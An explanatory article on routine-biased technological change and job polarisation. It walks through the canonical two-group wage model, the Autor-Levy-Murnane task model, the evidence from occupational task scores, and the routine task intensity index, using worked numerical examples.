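# Routine-Biased Technological Change and Job Polarisation

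## From skills to tasks: the puzzle of the shrinking middle

Routine-biased technological change is the hypothesis in labour economics that computer technology lowers demand for labour in routine tasks, regardless of the education of the people who do them. A task is routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit programmed rules, as in bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. The hypothesis dates from 2003, and economists soon applied it to a pattern that older theory had not predicted. In several rich countries, the share of employment in high-paid and low-paid jobs was rising while the share in middle-paid jobs was falling. Economists call this job polarisation.

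The hypothesis depends on the distinction between tasks, skills and occupations. A task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as checking a guest into a hotel. A skill is a worker's capacity to perform various tasks, inborn or acquired, such as a receptionist's French or calm manner. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Receptionists check guests in, take payments and deal with complaints about noise. A kiosk can handle check-in and payment but not the complaints. For most of the twentieth century, economists studying technology and wages made little use of these distinctions. They classified workers by schooling and did not consider the content of their jobs.

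### Two groups of workers

Under the older hypothesis, skill-biased technological change, new technology raises demand for more educated workers across the whole skill range. American wages in the 1980s made this persuasive. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) reports that young college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as young high-school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times in 1979 and 1.82 times in 1987. The supply of graduates grew throughout, which on its own should have lowered their relative wages, so something must have been raising demand for them.

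Katz and Murphy used 25 years of the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of work and pay, with records on about 1.4 million workers. They condensed these workers into two groups, college equivalents and high-school equivalents, counting a person with some college as roughly 0.7 of a high-school graduate and 0.3 of a college graduate. Economists now call the result the canonical model. Its central equation is short:

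log(w_C / w_H) = (1/σ) × [D − log(C / H)]

Here w_C and w_H are the wages of the two groups, C and H are the amounts of labour they supply, D is an index of relative demand for college labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity measures how readily one input or product replaces another when their relative price changes. If margarine becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to butter and a bakery raises its ratio of margarine to butter by 20 per cent, its elasticity is about 2. A bicycle maker still fits two wheels to each frame when wheels become cheaper, so its elasticity is zero. The higher σ is, the more readily employers substitute between graduates and non-graduates, and the less a glut of graduates reduces the college premium.

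Nobody can observe D. Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew along a straight line and fitted the equation to the data:

log(w_C / w_H) = −0.709 × log(C / H) + 0.033 × year + constant

The first coefficient implies an elasticity of about 1.41 (one divided by 0.709). With supply held fixed, rising demand would have pushed the premium up by about 3.3 per cent a year. But relative supply grew by about 4.5 per cent a year, which pushed the premium down by nearly as much, so the premium had almost no trend over the whole period. It still moved within the period because supply grew unevenly. The premium fell in the 1970s, when the supply of graduates grew faster than average, and jumped in the 1980s, when that growth slowed. Economists describe this as a race between education and technology.

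Attributing D to technology is an inference, because D is whatever the supply figures leave unexplained and would also include the effect of a steady weakening of trade unions. Katz and Murphy read most of it as skill-biased technological change because most of the shift towards educated workers happened within narrowly defined sectors, and so could not have come from the growth of graduate-heavy industries. They were also wary of their own elasticity estimate, which came from 25 yearly observations that were not independent of one another.

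The model also fitted a longer period well. In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) applied a version of it to the years 1914 to 2017 and estimated an elasticity of about 1.62. The premium fell slowly between 1939 and 1979 and then rose. They attributed 62 per cent of the difference in its growth between the two periods to slower growth in the supply of graduates. Rising returns to education accounted for 75 per cent of the increase in the variance of US wages between 1980 and 2000, so a model with two kinds of worker explained most of what economists wanted to explain about those decades.

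### Where two groups are too few

It did much less well afterwards. The same calculation gave 38 per cent for 2000 to 2017, and Katz, in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025), put the figure for 2000 to 2023 at 33 per cent. When fitted to the years up to 1987, the equation also predicts a far higher college premium in the early 2000s than the one that occurred. Economists corrected for this by letting demand growth slow after 1992, but a slowdown then is odd because computers were spreading through offices.

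Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, argues that such repairs account for most of the model's apparent success. The version with a break in 1992 closely fits the data from 1963 to 2005 but fits badly when Francis extends it back to 1914, and researchers have added further breaks to cover the earlier decades. These breaks may be real, but adding them means dropping the assumption that demand grows steadily, which the advice to fight inequality by expanding education relied on. Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2023) defend the model in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*. They show that better estimates of skill prices and supplies, which allow for differences in skill between birth cohorts, help explain why the premium moved differently for younger and older workers. Their work addresses a complaint about measurement, but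 other difficulties come from how the model represents technology.

One of them is that some groups' real wages fell. Behind the equation stands a production function, a formula for how much output the two groups produce together:

Q = [α(aC)^ρ + (1 − α)(bH)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Technology enters mainly through a and b, which multiply the effort of graduates and high-school workers respectively. Skill-biased change means that a grows faster than b. A rise in a raises both wages, because graduates produce more and high-school workers become more valuable as their labour becomes scarcer relative to effective graduate labour. At the elasticities above, a rise in b also raises both wages. A larger supply of graduates raises high-school wages too. Yet in Katz and Murphy's own data, the real weekly wage of full-time workers with exactly twelve years of schooling fell by about 4 per cent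 between 1979 and 1987. For men with that schooling and no more than five years of work experience, it fell by about 18 per cent.

Weaker unions and a minimum wage that lagged behind prices may account for part of the fall, so it does not refute the model outright. The model also allows for a fall, because a rise in α, the share of work activities that go to skilled labour, can lower the wage of less skilled workers. But the model does not determine which activities move, or why.

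The implied progress is also implausibly fast. If the whole demand trend in the 1992 estimates came from a growing faster than b, graduates' productivity had to rise by about 11 per cent a year relative to everyone else's for a quarter of a century. Unless high-school workers were getting worse at their jobs, national productivity should have surged, but it did not.

The model also has no machines that do a worker's job. Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, as a better oven does for a cook. They are substitutes when one can stand in for the other, as a dishwasher can for the person at the sink. The multipliers a and b represent only complements. The model allows substitution only between the two groups of workers, which leaves out much of what people mean by automation. Replacing workers with machines has not always favoured the educated, either. Sebastian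 and Biagi (2018) recall in *The Routine Biased Technical Change hypothesis* that textile machinery in the first Industrial Revolution displaced artisans in favour of unskilled labour.

But the pattern of employment did most to turn economists towards tasks. If technology favours skill at every level, employment should grow fastest in the best-paid occupations, more slowly in the middle and slowest at the bottom. Goos and Manning (2003), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, pointed out that the skill-biased and task-based hypotheses differ in their predictions for low-wage jobs, which skill-biased change should eliminate. In Britain, the employment shares of both the lowest-paid and highest-paid jobs had risen since 1975. Similar growth at both ends appeared in the United States in the 1990s. Plotted against occupational wages, employment growth formed a U shape, which a model with only two groups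 of workers cannot capture because it has no middle group.

### How to draw a polarisation chart

We can build the kind of chart that produces the U-shape from an invented economy with five occupations. We rank the occupations by mean wage in a base year, then record each one's share of total employment in that year and again twenty years later.

| Occupation | Mean hourly wage, base year | Employment share, base year | Share 20 years later | Change, percentage points |
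|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | $9 | 15% | 19% | +4 |
| Assembly workers | $12 | 20% | 17% | −3 |
| Bookkeepers | $15 | 30% | 24% | −6 |
| Technicians | $21 | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Managers | $30 | 15% | 19% | +4 |

A line chart of the table's last column, with occupations in the order listed, starts high, falls to its lowest point at the bookkeepers and rises again. This pattern is employment polarisation, in which the employment shares of high-wage and low-wage occupations rise while the share of middle-wage ones falls. Skill-biased change would have produced a line that rises from cleaners to managers. Published charts show a few hundred occupations, usually weighted by size and often with a smooth curve through the points.

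The chart keeps occupations ranked by their base-year wages so that it doesn't mix changes in pay with changes in employment. Suppose bookkeepers' pay falls so far over the twenty years that assembly workers overtake them. If the chart ranked occupations by final wages, the bookkeepers' job losses would appear nearer the bottom of the scale.

Such charts mislead people in two ways. First, shares must add up to 100%, so when some occupations' shares rise, others' must fall, even in a boom. If total employment in the example grows from 1,000 people to 1,300, the number of bookkeepers rises from 300 to 312, but their share falls by six percentage points. Second, the charts use each occupation's mean wage, although wages vary within occupations. A senior bookkeeper may earn more than a junior manager, so the charts don't show how many people earn middling pay.

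Wage polarisation occurs when wages grow faster in occupations at the top and bottom of the ranking than in the middle, for example if cleaners' pay rises by 10 per cent, bookkeepers' by 2 per cent and managers' by 15 per cent. Employment polarisation can occur without it. Salvatori (2015), in *The anatomy of job polarisation in the UK*, notes that studies had found wage polarisation across occupations only in the United States in the 1990s, and not in Germany or Canada.

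### Three claims in one

To explain the U-shape, economists needed a theory in which technology could take over some activities and leave others to people. Autor, Levy and Murnane supplied the core of it in 2003, with a model in which computers take over routine tasks as computing gets cheaper. In such a theory, who does what depends on comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one task than at another, compared with other workers or machines. A lawyer may type twice as fast as the office assistant and still hand over the typing, because the lawyer is ten times better at drafting contracts and typing takes time away from drafting. Similarly, a computer can change people's work if it is cheap enough at some of their tasks for employers to move them to the others, even if it doesn't outperform them at everything.

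The popular version of the story makes three claims: computers replace people in routine tasks, routine tasks are in the middle of the wage ranking, and therefore the middle shrinks. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, because the first is about machines and their cost, the second is about how a particular country pays its workers at a particular time, and the third is about how an entire labour market adjusts.

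Computers don't replace clerks where clerks are cheap and software is expensive, because firms there keep their ledgers by hand. The middle may still shrink for other reasons, such as offshoring (moving tasks to workers in another country). A U-shaped chart therefore doesn't prove that computers were responsible.

The claim that routine jobs pay middling wages fails in an economy where most people farm or sell goods in the street and an office clerk is among the better paid. Computers that replace clerks there reduce the number of better-paid jobs without shrinking the middle.

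The conclusion can fail even when both premises hold, because occupations are bundles of tasks. Bookkeepers whose software adds up the columns may spend the time advising clients, and cheaper bookkeeping may bring in more customers, so that employment holds steady while the work changes. There is some evidence that routine work can decline without the middle disappearing. *Job Polarisation in the UK: An Assessment Using Longitudinal Data*, which follows a single British cohort from 1981 to 2004, reports shifts in employment that fit the replacement of routine work, but finds that the largest number of jobs was still in the middle of the wage range. However, a single cohort that moves up the pay scale as it ages does not represent a whole labour market well. The finding is also compatible with a shrinking middle, since bookkeeping in the invented economy above declines more than any other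 occupation but remains the largest.

The three claims do not imply wage polarisation. Bookkeepers who lose their jobs and look for cleaning work add to the supply of cleaners, which can hold down cleaners' pay even as employment in cleaning grows.

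## Why cheaper computers move people out of routine tasks

Economists had called the link between computers and educated workers "skill-biased technological change" without explaining it. To find an explanation, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, broke work into tasks, asked which ones a computer could perform, and worked out what happens to everyone's jobs as computing gets cheaper.

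### Rules that a programmer can write down

The Jacquard loom of 1801, arguably the first digital computer, wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Modern computers still carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly, but the real price of computing power has fallen more than a trillion-fold. Stored instructions can cover every contingency in a routine task, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line or moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line.

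Autor and colleagues called a task routine if its rules could be stated in computer code. They classed driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as non-routine because nobody could state the rules for either, although most adults would call both routine (machines now do both, largely by learning from examples). The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the obstacle in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." He observed that thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. An experienced driver slows down when a pedestrian looks likely to step off the kerb, but could not list the cues a programmer would need.

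Whether a task is routine also depends on where people do it. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1960 that controlling a machine's environment can substitute for making the machine flexible. A robot that cannot find a windscreen in a cluttered garage can fit one if the windscreen always arrives in the same position.

Autor and colleagues divided tasks into routine and non-routine, and into cognitive and manual, and made a prediction for each combination.

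| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. **Prediction:** computers replace many workers. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. **Prediction:** computers strongly complement workers. |
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. **Prediction:** computers replace many workers. | Cleaning, lorry driving. **Prediction:** computers do little to replace or complement workers. |

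The predicted movement of people out of routine cognitive work would reverse an earlier trend. Machines had replaced repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, but earlier office technology had increased the demand for people to process information, and the number of clerks grew rapidly in the nineteenth century. Computers also create more information, but they can process it as well.

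Later papers call non-routine cognitive tasks "abstract tasks". Computers raise the value of this work by supplying more and better information. A lawyer's advice improves when a search turns up all the relevant cases, and a manager makes better decisions with up-to-date market data.

### From a cheaper computer to a different job

The formal model rests on three assumptions. Computers substitute for people more readily in routine tasks than in abstract ones. Routine and abstract tasks are imperfect substitutes for each other, so a law firm can't make up for a lack of lawyers by doing more filing. And more routine input makes abstract work more productive, as the case search does for the lawyer. All three are built into one production function:

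Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here Q is output, which sells at a price of one. L_R is labour in routine tasks, L_N is labour in abstract tasks (N stands for non-routine), and C is computer capital. The model measures all three inputs by the work they do, not by hours or numbers of machines. Adding C to L_R makes computers perfect substitutes for routine labour, so a unit of bookkeeping is worth the same whether a person or a computer does it. Perfect substitution is a simplification, since the argument only needs computers to be better substitutes for routine labour than for abstract labour.

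The exponents imply an elasticity of substitution of one between routine and abstract input. As a result, firms spend a share β of their costs on abstract input and the rest on routine input. If the price of routine input halves, they buy enough more of it to keep these shares the same.

Firms can buy as much computer capital as they like at a price ρ per unit, which falls over time for reasons outside the model. The routine wage, the pay for one unit of routine work, must equal ρ because no firm would pay a person more than a computer costs for the same work, and no firm would buy computers if people accepted less. Autor and colleagues thought the routine wage was probably below ρ before the computer era, so the model applies only once computers are cheap enough to compete with clerks.

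Let θ be the amount of routine input, from people and computers together, per unit of abstract input. Firms pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, which gives two equations:

w_R = (1 − β) × θ^(−β) = ρ

w_N = β × θ^(1−β)

Suppose that β is 0.5 and that ρ falls from 50 cents to 25 cents. The first equation becomes ρ = 0.5/√θ, so √θ must rise from 1 to 2, and θ from 1 to 4. The second becomes w_N = 0.5 × √θ, so the wage for abstract work rises from 50 cents to $1.

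| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computer capital, ρ | $0.50 | $0.25 | halves |
| Routine wage per unit of work | $0.50 | $0.25 | halves |
| Routine input per unit of abstract input, θ | 1 | 4 | fourfold |
| Abstract wage per unit of work | $0.50 | $1.00 | doubles |
| Abstract wage divided by routine wage | 1 | 4 | fourfold |

The abstract wage rises even though nobody has become better at abstract work, because each unit of that work is now combined with four times as much routine input. How far it rises depends on β. If abstract work accounts for 80 per cent of costs, halving ρ raises the abstract wage by only about 19 per cent, because routine input is a small part of production.

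Everyone in the model can do both kinds of task, but not equally well, and each person chooses the one that pays more. For example, suppose three clerks can each do 40 units of routine work an hour. In an hour of abstract work, Ana could do 32 units, Ben 16 and Carl 8. At the old wages, all three earn $20 an hour as clerks, and even Ana would earn only $16 in abstract work. At the new wages, clerical work pays $10 an hour. Ana moves to abstract work and earns $32. Ben also moves and earns $16, which is more than he would now earn as a clerk but less than his old $20. Carl would earn only $8 in abstract work, so he remains a clerk at half his former pay.

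People like Ana and Ben leave routine work just as firms want more routine input, so computers must supply the whole increase and replace the people who left. Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of abstract input and 100 of routine input, 80 of them from people and 20 from computers. After the price of computers falls, some workers switch, and people now supply 120 units of abstract input and 50 of routine input. Firms now want four units of routine input for each abstract one, or 480 in total, so computers supply the other 430.

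The model assumes that workers can switch tasks freely and that everyone finds work. Autor and colleagues noted that if workers were tied to their tasks, cheaper computers would still change the productivity of each task as they do in the model, but nobody would switch tasks.

### Which industries buy the computers

Computer prices fell for every firm at once, so the basic model predicts little more than a national trend, which many other changes over the same decades could also have caused. Autor and colleagues therefore let β differ between industries to get testable predictions. An industry with a low β depends heavily on routine work.

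Suppose that routine input makes up 80 per cent of costs at a firm that processes insurance claims and 20 per cent at an architects' practice. Suppose also that a 1 per cent price cut raises either firm's sales by 2 per cent, and that ρ falls by 1 per cent while the abstract wage does not change.

| Approximate change | Claims processor | Architects |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and price per unit of output | −0.8% | −0.2% |
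| Sales | +1.6% | +0.4% |
| Routine input per unit of output | +0.2% | +0.8% |
| **Total routine input** | **+1.8%** | **+1.2%** |
| Abstract input per unit of output | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| **Total abstract input** | **+0.8%** | **+0.2%** |

The claims processor's costs fall more than the architects' because it spends a larger share of its budget on the input that got cheaper. It passes the saving on to customers and sells more. Both firms also replace a little abstract input with routine input in each unit of output. The architects increase routine input per unit by more, but the claims processor's extra sales outweigh the difference, so it increases both inputs by more overall.

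These results depend on the model's assumption that a 1 per cent price cut always raises sales by more than 1 per cent. If the cut raised sales by only half a per cent, total routine input would grow by 0.6 per cent at the claims processor and 0.9 per cent at the architects, and both would need less abstract input than before.

People are leaving routine work in the economy as a whole, so the extra routine input has to come from computers. Autor and colleagues concluded that industries that started with more routine work would buy more computers. They also expected the industries that invested most in computers to show the largest falls in routine labour and the largest rises in abstract labour. The model supports the prediction about routine labour less firmly than the others, because a firm pays the same for a unit of routine work from a person or a computer. The equations therefore determine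 each industry's total routine input but not how it divides between people and computers.

Employment in routine-heavy industries could rise or fall. Consumers should spend a larger share of their money on what these industries produce, but these industries also replace more of their workers with computers.

Autor and colleagues expected the same shift within occupations, with the largest changes where employers invested most in computers. Their example was secretaries, whose mix of tasks changed while their job title stayed the same. In 1976 the US Department of Labor's handbook of occupations described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties, and mentioned typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

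### How the middle came into it

This model does not predict that the middle of the wage ranking will shrink. Autor and colleagues left out non-routine manual work, such as cleaning and lorry driving, because they held that computers neither strongly replaced nor strongly complemented it. People who leave routine work can therefore move only into abstract work. Educated workers tend to have a comparative advantage there, so the model predicts rising demand for education, as skill-biased technological change does. The model adds a mechanism and the prediction that tasks should change even among people with the same schooling. It also omits new products and new ways of organising firms, both of which might raise the demand for skill.

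Goos and Manning linked routine work to polarisation by asking where routine jobs stood in the wage ranking. Bookkeeping and skilled craft work require precision, so their workers were never the least skilled. But machines can also supply precision. Filling shelves depends on hand-eye coordination, which almost everyone has but which engineers found extremely hard to build into a machine. Work that nearly everyone finds easy tends to pay badly, even when no machine can do it.

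To check this, Goos and Manning combined American wages from 1983 with the task scores used in the 2003 paper. They divided workers into thirds by wage and calculated what percentage of each third worked in occupations with an above-average score for each kind of task.

| Task | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, analytical | 17% | 48% | 88% |
| Abstract, interactive | 3% | 14% | 59% |
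| Routine cognitive | 37% | 63% | 43% |
| Routine manual | 28% | 58% | 35% |
| Non-routine manual | 49% | 33% | 31% |

Routine cognitive and routine manual work are both most common in middle-paid jobs. Abstract work is concentrated in the best-paid jobs, and non-routine manual work is most common in the worst-paid. But more than a third of the lowest-paid workers were in jobs with above-average routine cognitive scores, so computers could threaten many low-paid jobs as well.

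If computers reduce employment in routine jobs, and those jobs are mostly in the middle of the pay range, the shares of employment at the top and bottom should rise. Goos and Manning went further than the 2003 paper by describing low-paid non-routine work as complementary to technology, but their argument doesn't depend on that claim. When bookkeeping jobs disappear, cleaners' share of employment rises even if nobody hires an extra cleaner. For the number of cleaners to grow, either displaced workers must take up cleaning or people must want more of it.

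Pay was harder to explain. Goos and Manning found that wages in Britain's worst jobs were falling relative to those in the middle, even though rising relative demand should have pushed them up. *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (2006), by Autor, Katz and Kearney, shows how this could happen, using an extended model that adds non-routine manual tasks to production and divides workers by education. College graduates do abstract work. High-school workers choose between routine and manual work; they are equally good at manual work but differ in their ability at routine tasks. The model therefore assumes that a displaced clerk can move down to cleaning but not up to management.

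When the price of computers (ρ) falls, the high-school workers who are worst at routine tasks move into manual jobs. Cheaper routine input raises the manual wage by making manual workers more productive, but the new arrivals lower it by competing for the same jobs. The model doesn't determine which effect is stronger. The abstract wage always rises, because displaced workers can't enter abstract work.

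The manual wage always rises relative to the pay for a unit of routine work. But wage surveys record what people in each job earn, which also depends on who holds the job. Suppose three clerks can do 10, 20 and 24 units of routine work an hour at $1 a unit, while cleaning pays $9 an hour. The clerks earn $18 on average, twice as much as a cleaner. Now suppose the routine wage falls to 80 cents a unit and cleaners' pay falls to $8.50. The slowest clerk would earn only $8, so leaves to become a cleaner. The other two have each taken a 20 per cent pay cut, but they average $17.60, slightly more than twice a cleaner's pay, so the measured gap between clerks and cleaners has widened.

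This can continue only while people still do routine work. If ρ falls so far that computers do all of it, no more displaced clerks arrive to compete for manual jobs, and further falls in the price raise both manual and abstract wages. In this model they rise by the same percentage because the three economists chose a simple production function. They thought computers in fact complement abstract work more strongly than manual work, in which case managers would still gain more than cleaners.

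## How routine work is measured, and the first test

To test their model, Autor and two colleagues had to measure how much routine work Americans did in 1960 and in 1998. Censuses and wage surveys record people's occupations but not what they do all day. So the economists used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the US Department of Labor first issued in 1939 to help public employment offices place job seekers.

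### Five scores from an employment-office handbook

The department's examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales covering training times, physical demands, aptitudes and temperaments. The scales were not designed to measure routine work, so Autor and colleagues chose the five that seemed closest to the tasks in their theory, and split abstract work into analytic and interactive tasks.

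| Kind of task | Scale in the Dictionary | What examiners rated | Examples from their handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, analytic | Mathematics | The level of mathematics a job requires | Adding two-digit numbers (lowest); analysing the aerodynamics of aircraft (highest) |
| Abstract, interactive | Direction, control and planning | Responsibility for directing or planning an activity | Prosecuting a court case, commanding a fishing crew |
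| Routine cognitive | Set limits, tolerances or standards | Meeting precise limits or standards | Running a billing machine, checking a bottle's dimensions with gauges |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Handling small objects quickly or accurately | Fitting hands to watches, packing fruit and eggs |
| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | Moving hands and feet together in response to what one sees | Driving a bus, pruning trees, performing gymnastics |

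Census occupations are far broader than the Dictionary's. Autor and colleagues linked them using a 1971 survey in which experts had matched some 60,000 workers to Dictionary occupations. Autor and colleagues averaged the 1977 Dictionary scores within each census occupation, separately for men and women, and assigned those averages to everyone in the 1960 to 1998 data. A bookkeeper in 1998 therefore has the same scores as one in 1960, and the national average changes only when people move between occupations.

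The raw scores have no natural unit, so a finger dexterity score of 4 does not mean twice as much dexterity as a score of 2. Autor and colleagues therefore replaced scores with ranks. They sorted the 1960 workforce into 1,120 groups by industry, sex and education, and ranked the groups by average score. Suppose that women with high-school diplomas in insurance stood at the 80th centile for routine cognitive work, meaning that 80 per cent of the workforce belonged to groups with lower scores. If many of these women have left clerical jobs by 1998, and the group's average score has fallen to the level of the 65th centile in 1960, the group is given a value of 65 for 1998. The national average in 1960 is 50 by construction. A fall of nine centiles in that average is a move down the 1960 ranking, not a 9 per cent drop in the time people spend on routine tasks.

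The two scales for routine work are the weakest part of this measurement. The theory concerns whether a programmer could write down the rules for a task, and neither scale measures that. Finger dexterity measures nimbleness, but a surgeon needs nimble fingers for work that nobody has reduced to rules. Even the handbook's example of packing fruit and eggs involves fragile, irregular objects that are awkward for a machine. "Set limits, tolerances or standards" measures precision. Clerks and machinists need precision, but so does an anaesthetist who keeps a patient's blood pressure within a set range.

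Still, the scales pick out many of the right jobs, such as typists and assembly workers, who score highly. Random errors in the scales would mostly hide real relationships. Systematic errors would do more damage, and they are a concern because finger dexterity was closely related to the kinds of work women did. In 1960 the average woman was at the 69th centile for finger dexterity and the average man at the 43rd.

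### The test on 140 industries

The model predicted that industries with more routine work before computers arrived would buy more of them. For each of 140 industries, Autor and colleagues added up the two routine scores in 1960 and divided by the sum of all five. This routine share averaged 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. They then ranked the industries from 0 to 100 by the proportion of workers who used a computer at work in 1997, and estimated how the rank depended on the routine share:

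computer rank in 1997 = −24.56 + 1.85 × routine share in 1960

The equation predicts that an industry with a routine share 10 points higher than another's will be about 19 places higher in the computer ranking, which corresponds to a difference of about 13 percentage points in the share of workers using computers. The standard error of the coefficient is 0.48, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the R² is only 0.10, so routine shares account for just a tenth of the variation in the ranks. The survey counted only machines with a keyboard and monitor, which excluded electronic cash registers and hand-held devices, so a shop could have automated much of its stock-keeping and still have looked uncomputerised.

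Next came the trends in people's work. This table gives the average centile for each kind of task, and splits the change by sex.

| Kind of task | 1970 | 1998 | Change, everyone | Change, men | Change, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 51.9 | 58.7 | +6.8 | +2.9 | +16.2 |
| Interactive | 50.7 | 62.2 | +11.5 | +3.1 | +31.8 |
| Routine cognitive | 53.1 | 44.4 | −8.7 | −4.2 | −16.6 |
| Routine manual | 53.5 | 49.2 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −14.0 |
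| Non-routine manual | 46.2 | 41.3 | −4.9 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s before declining. Most of the decline happened within industries, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the economy was merely shifting from factories to services. In the 1990s, for example, routine cognitive work fell at a rate of 4.9 centiles a decade, and changes within industries accounted for 3.6 of those.

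Women's work changed several times as much as men's. Women were entering the labour market in large numbers and gaining qualifications, which could have moved them out of typing pools even without computers, so Autor and colleagues ran their main tests separately for each sex. Computer use was associated with less routine work and more analytic work for both sexes, though for women its link with interactive work was too weak to distinguish from chance.

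The fall in non-routine manual work is harder to reconcile with job polarisation, which should increase this kind of low-paid work. The 2003 model makes no prediction about such work. The scale used to measure it also covers farm work and driving, so it is a poor guide to the number of cleaners and carers. The decline had nearly stopped by the 1990s.

To connect the trends to computers, the economists compared industries that computerised quickly with those that computerised slowly. The next table gives their estimates for each decade, with standard errors in brackets. A coefficient of −17.6 means that in an industry where computer use grew by 10 percentage points more per decade than in another, routine cognitive work fell by about 1.8 centiles more per decade.

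| Kind of task | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 7.5 (5.3) | 9.1 (4.2) | 14.0 (5.0) | 12.0 (4.7) |
| Interactive | 7.6 (6.6) | 10.8 (5.7) | 17.2 (6.3) | 14.8 (5.5) |
| Routine cognitive | −3.9 (4.5) | −11.0 (5.4) | −13.9 (5.7) | −17.6 (5.5) |
| Routine manual | +4.2 (3.5) | −6.6 (4.8) | −5.9 (5.6) | −24.7 (5.8) |

In the average industry, computer use rose by about 19 percentage points a decade. Multiplying this by the coefficient of −17.6 gives a predicted fall in routine cognitive work of 3.4 centiles a decade, almost all of the 3.6 that occurred within industries in the 1990s.

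The 1960s column is a check on cause and effect. If the industries that later bought computers were already moving away from routine work, something else must have started the shift. No coefficient for the 1960s is statistically significant, which Autor and colleagues found reassuring. It is reassuring for routine work but less so for abstract work, because the 1960s coefficient for analytic tasks differs from the 1970s one by far less than its standard error. The data therefore cannot rule out that these industries began shifting towards analytic work before they had computers. The link between computer adoption and routine manual work is significant only in the 1990s.

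The choice of scales also affects the results. Autor and colleagues repeated the analysis after replacing each of the four scales with a composite of several similar ones. The broad pattern held, but the link between computers and routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s. The link between computers and interactive work was already significant in the 1960s, which the theory does not explain.

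Another check supports the theory more firmly. The economists used national accounts data on investment in 42 broad sectors to test whether investment in general, rather than investment in computers, accounted for the changes. Once they allowed for spending on computers, investment in general explained very little of the changes.

### Same schooling, same job title

Industries that bought computers were also hiring more graduates, as skill-biased technological change predicts. If that hiring fully explained the change in tasks, measuring tasks would add nothing to measuring education. Autor and colleagues therefore looked at people with the same level of schooling between 1980 and 1998.

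Workers with a high-school diploma or some college moved out of routine occupations much faster in industries that computerised quickly. The estimates for college graduates and high-school dropouts were all in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. Graduates did little routine work to begin with. The economists were less sure how to explain the result for dropouts, but suggested that they might have lacked the training to switch to other tasks.

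Changes among people with the same schooling made up 92 per cent of the fall in routine cognitive work that computers could account for and 78 per cent of the rise in interactive work, but only 24 per cent of the rise in analytic work. Industries got most of their extra analytic work by employing a more educated workforce, which is broadly consistent with the older hypothesis.

None of these figures capture changes in the tasks within an occupation. To measure those changes, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 edition of the Dictionary with the 1991 revision for 470 occupations. Where computer use grew faster, the examiners recorded larger falls in routine cognitive work and larger rises in interactive work. Analytic work fell slightly on average, but less so where computer use grew faster. Changes in routine manual work had no clear relationship with the growth in computer use. Controlling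 for changes in the education and sex of the people in each occupation made little difference to these results. The examiners had not revisited every job, and Autor and colleagues treated the others as unchanged, so they probably understated how much occupations had changed.

The paper's best-known result combines all these shifts. Autor and colleagues estimated how many graduates an industry or occupation tends to employ given its mix of tasks. They multiplied these estimates by the task changes predicted from computerisation, and compared the total with the rise in demand for graduates implied by the canonical model of two groups of workers. According to the abstract, task changes can explain 60 per cent of the shift towards college labour between 1970 and 1998. The detailed calculation gives 60 to 90 per cent for 1980 to 1998, depending on the elasticity of substitution. It gives 20 to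 25 per cent for 1970 to 1998 when only movement between occupations is counted.

Even the estimate for the shorter period is uncertain. The task changes predicted from the spread of computers would have raised the college share of employment by 3.7 percentage points a decade, while the observed task changes would have raised it by only 2.4. The estimate can be right only if other forces partly offset the effect of computers on tasks. The calculation also treats the spread of computers as an outside cause of task changes, although in the model firms choose both together. Autor and colleagues called the exercise illustrative.

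### One number for each occupation

Later studies often merge the two routine scores into one and the two abstract scores into another, then combine these with the manual score in a single index of routine task intensity (RTI):

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index rises with the routine score and falls with the other two. The example below calculates the index for three jobs, using invented scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

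| Job | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Calculation | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.08 − 0 − 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Cleaner | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.69 − 1.61 − 0 | −0.92 |
| Manager | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1.10 − 0 − 2.08 | −0.98 |

The cleaner and the manager have almost the same RTI although their jobs have little in common. This suits the study of polarisation, in which both ends of the wage ranking should gain from the decline of routine work, but the index alone cannot separate good jobs from bad ones. The manager does more routine work than the cleaner but has a lower RTI, because the index measures routine work relative to a job's other tasks.

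Less obviously, a job also looks less routine on the RTI if it demands more of every task in the same proportion. If the clerk's scores all doubled to 16, 2 and 4, the balance between tasks would be the same, but the RTI would fall from 1.39 to 0.69, because the formula adds one logarithm and subtracts two.

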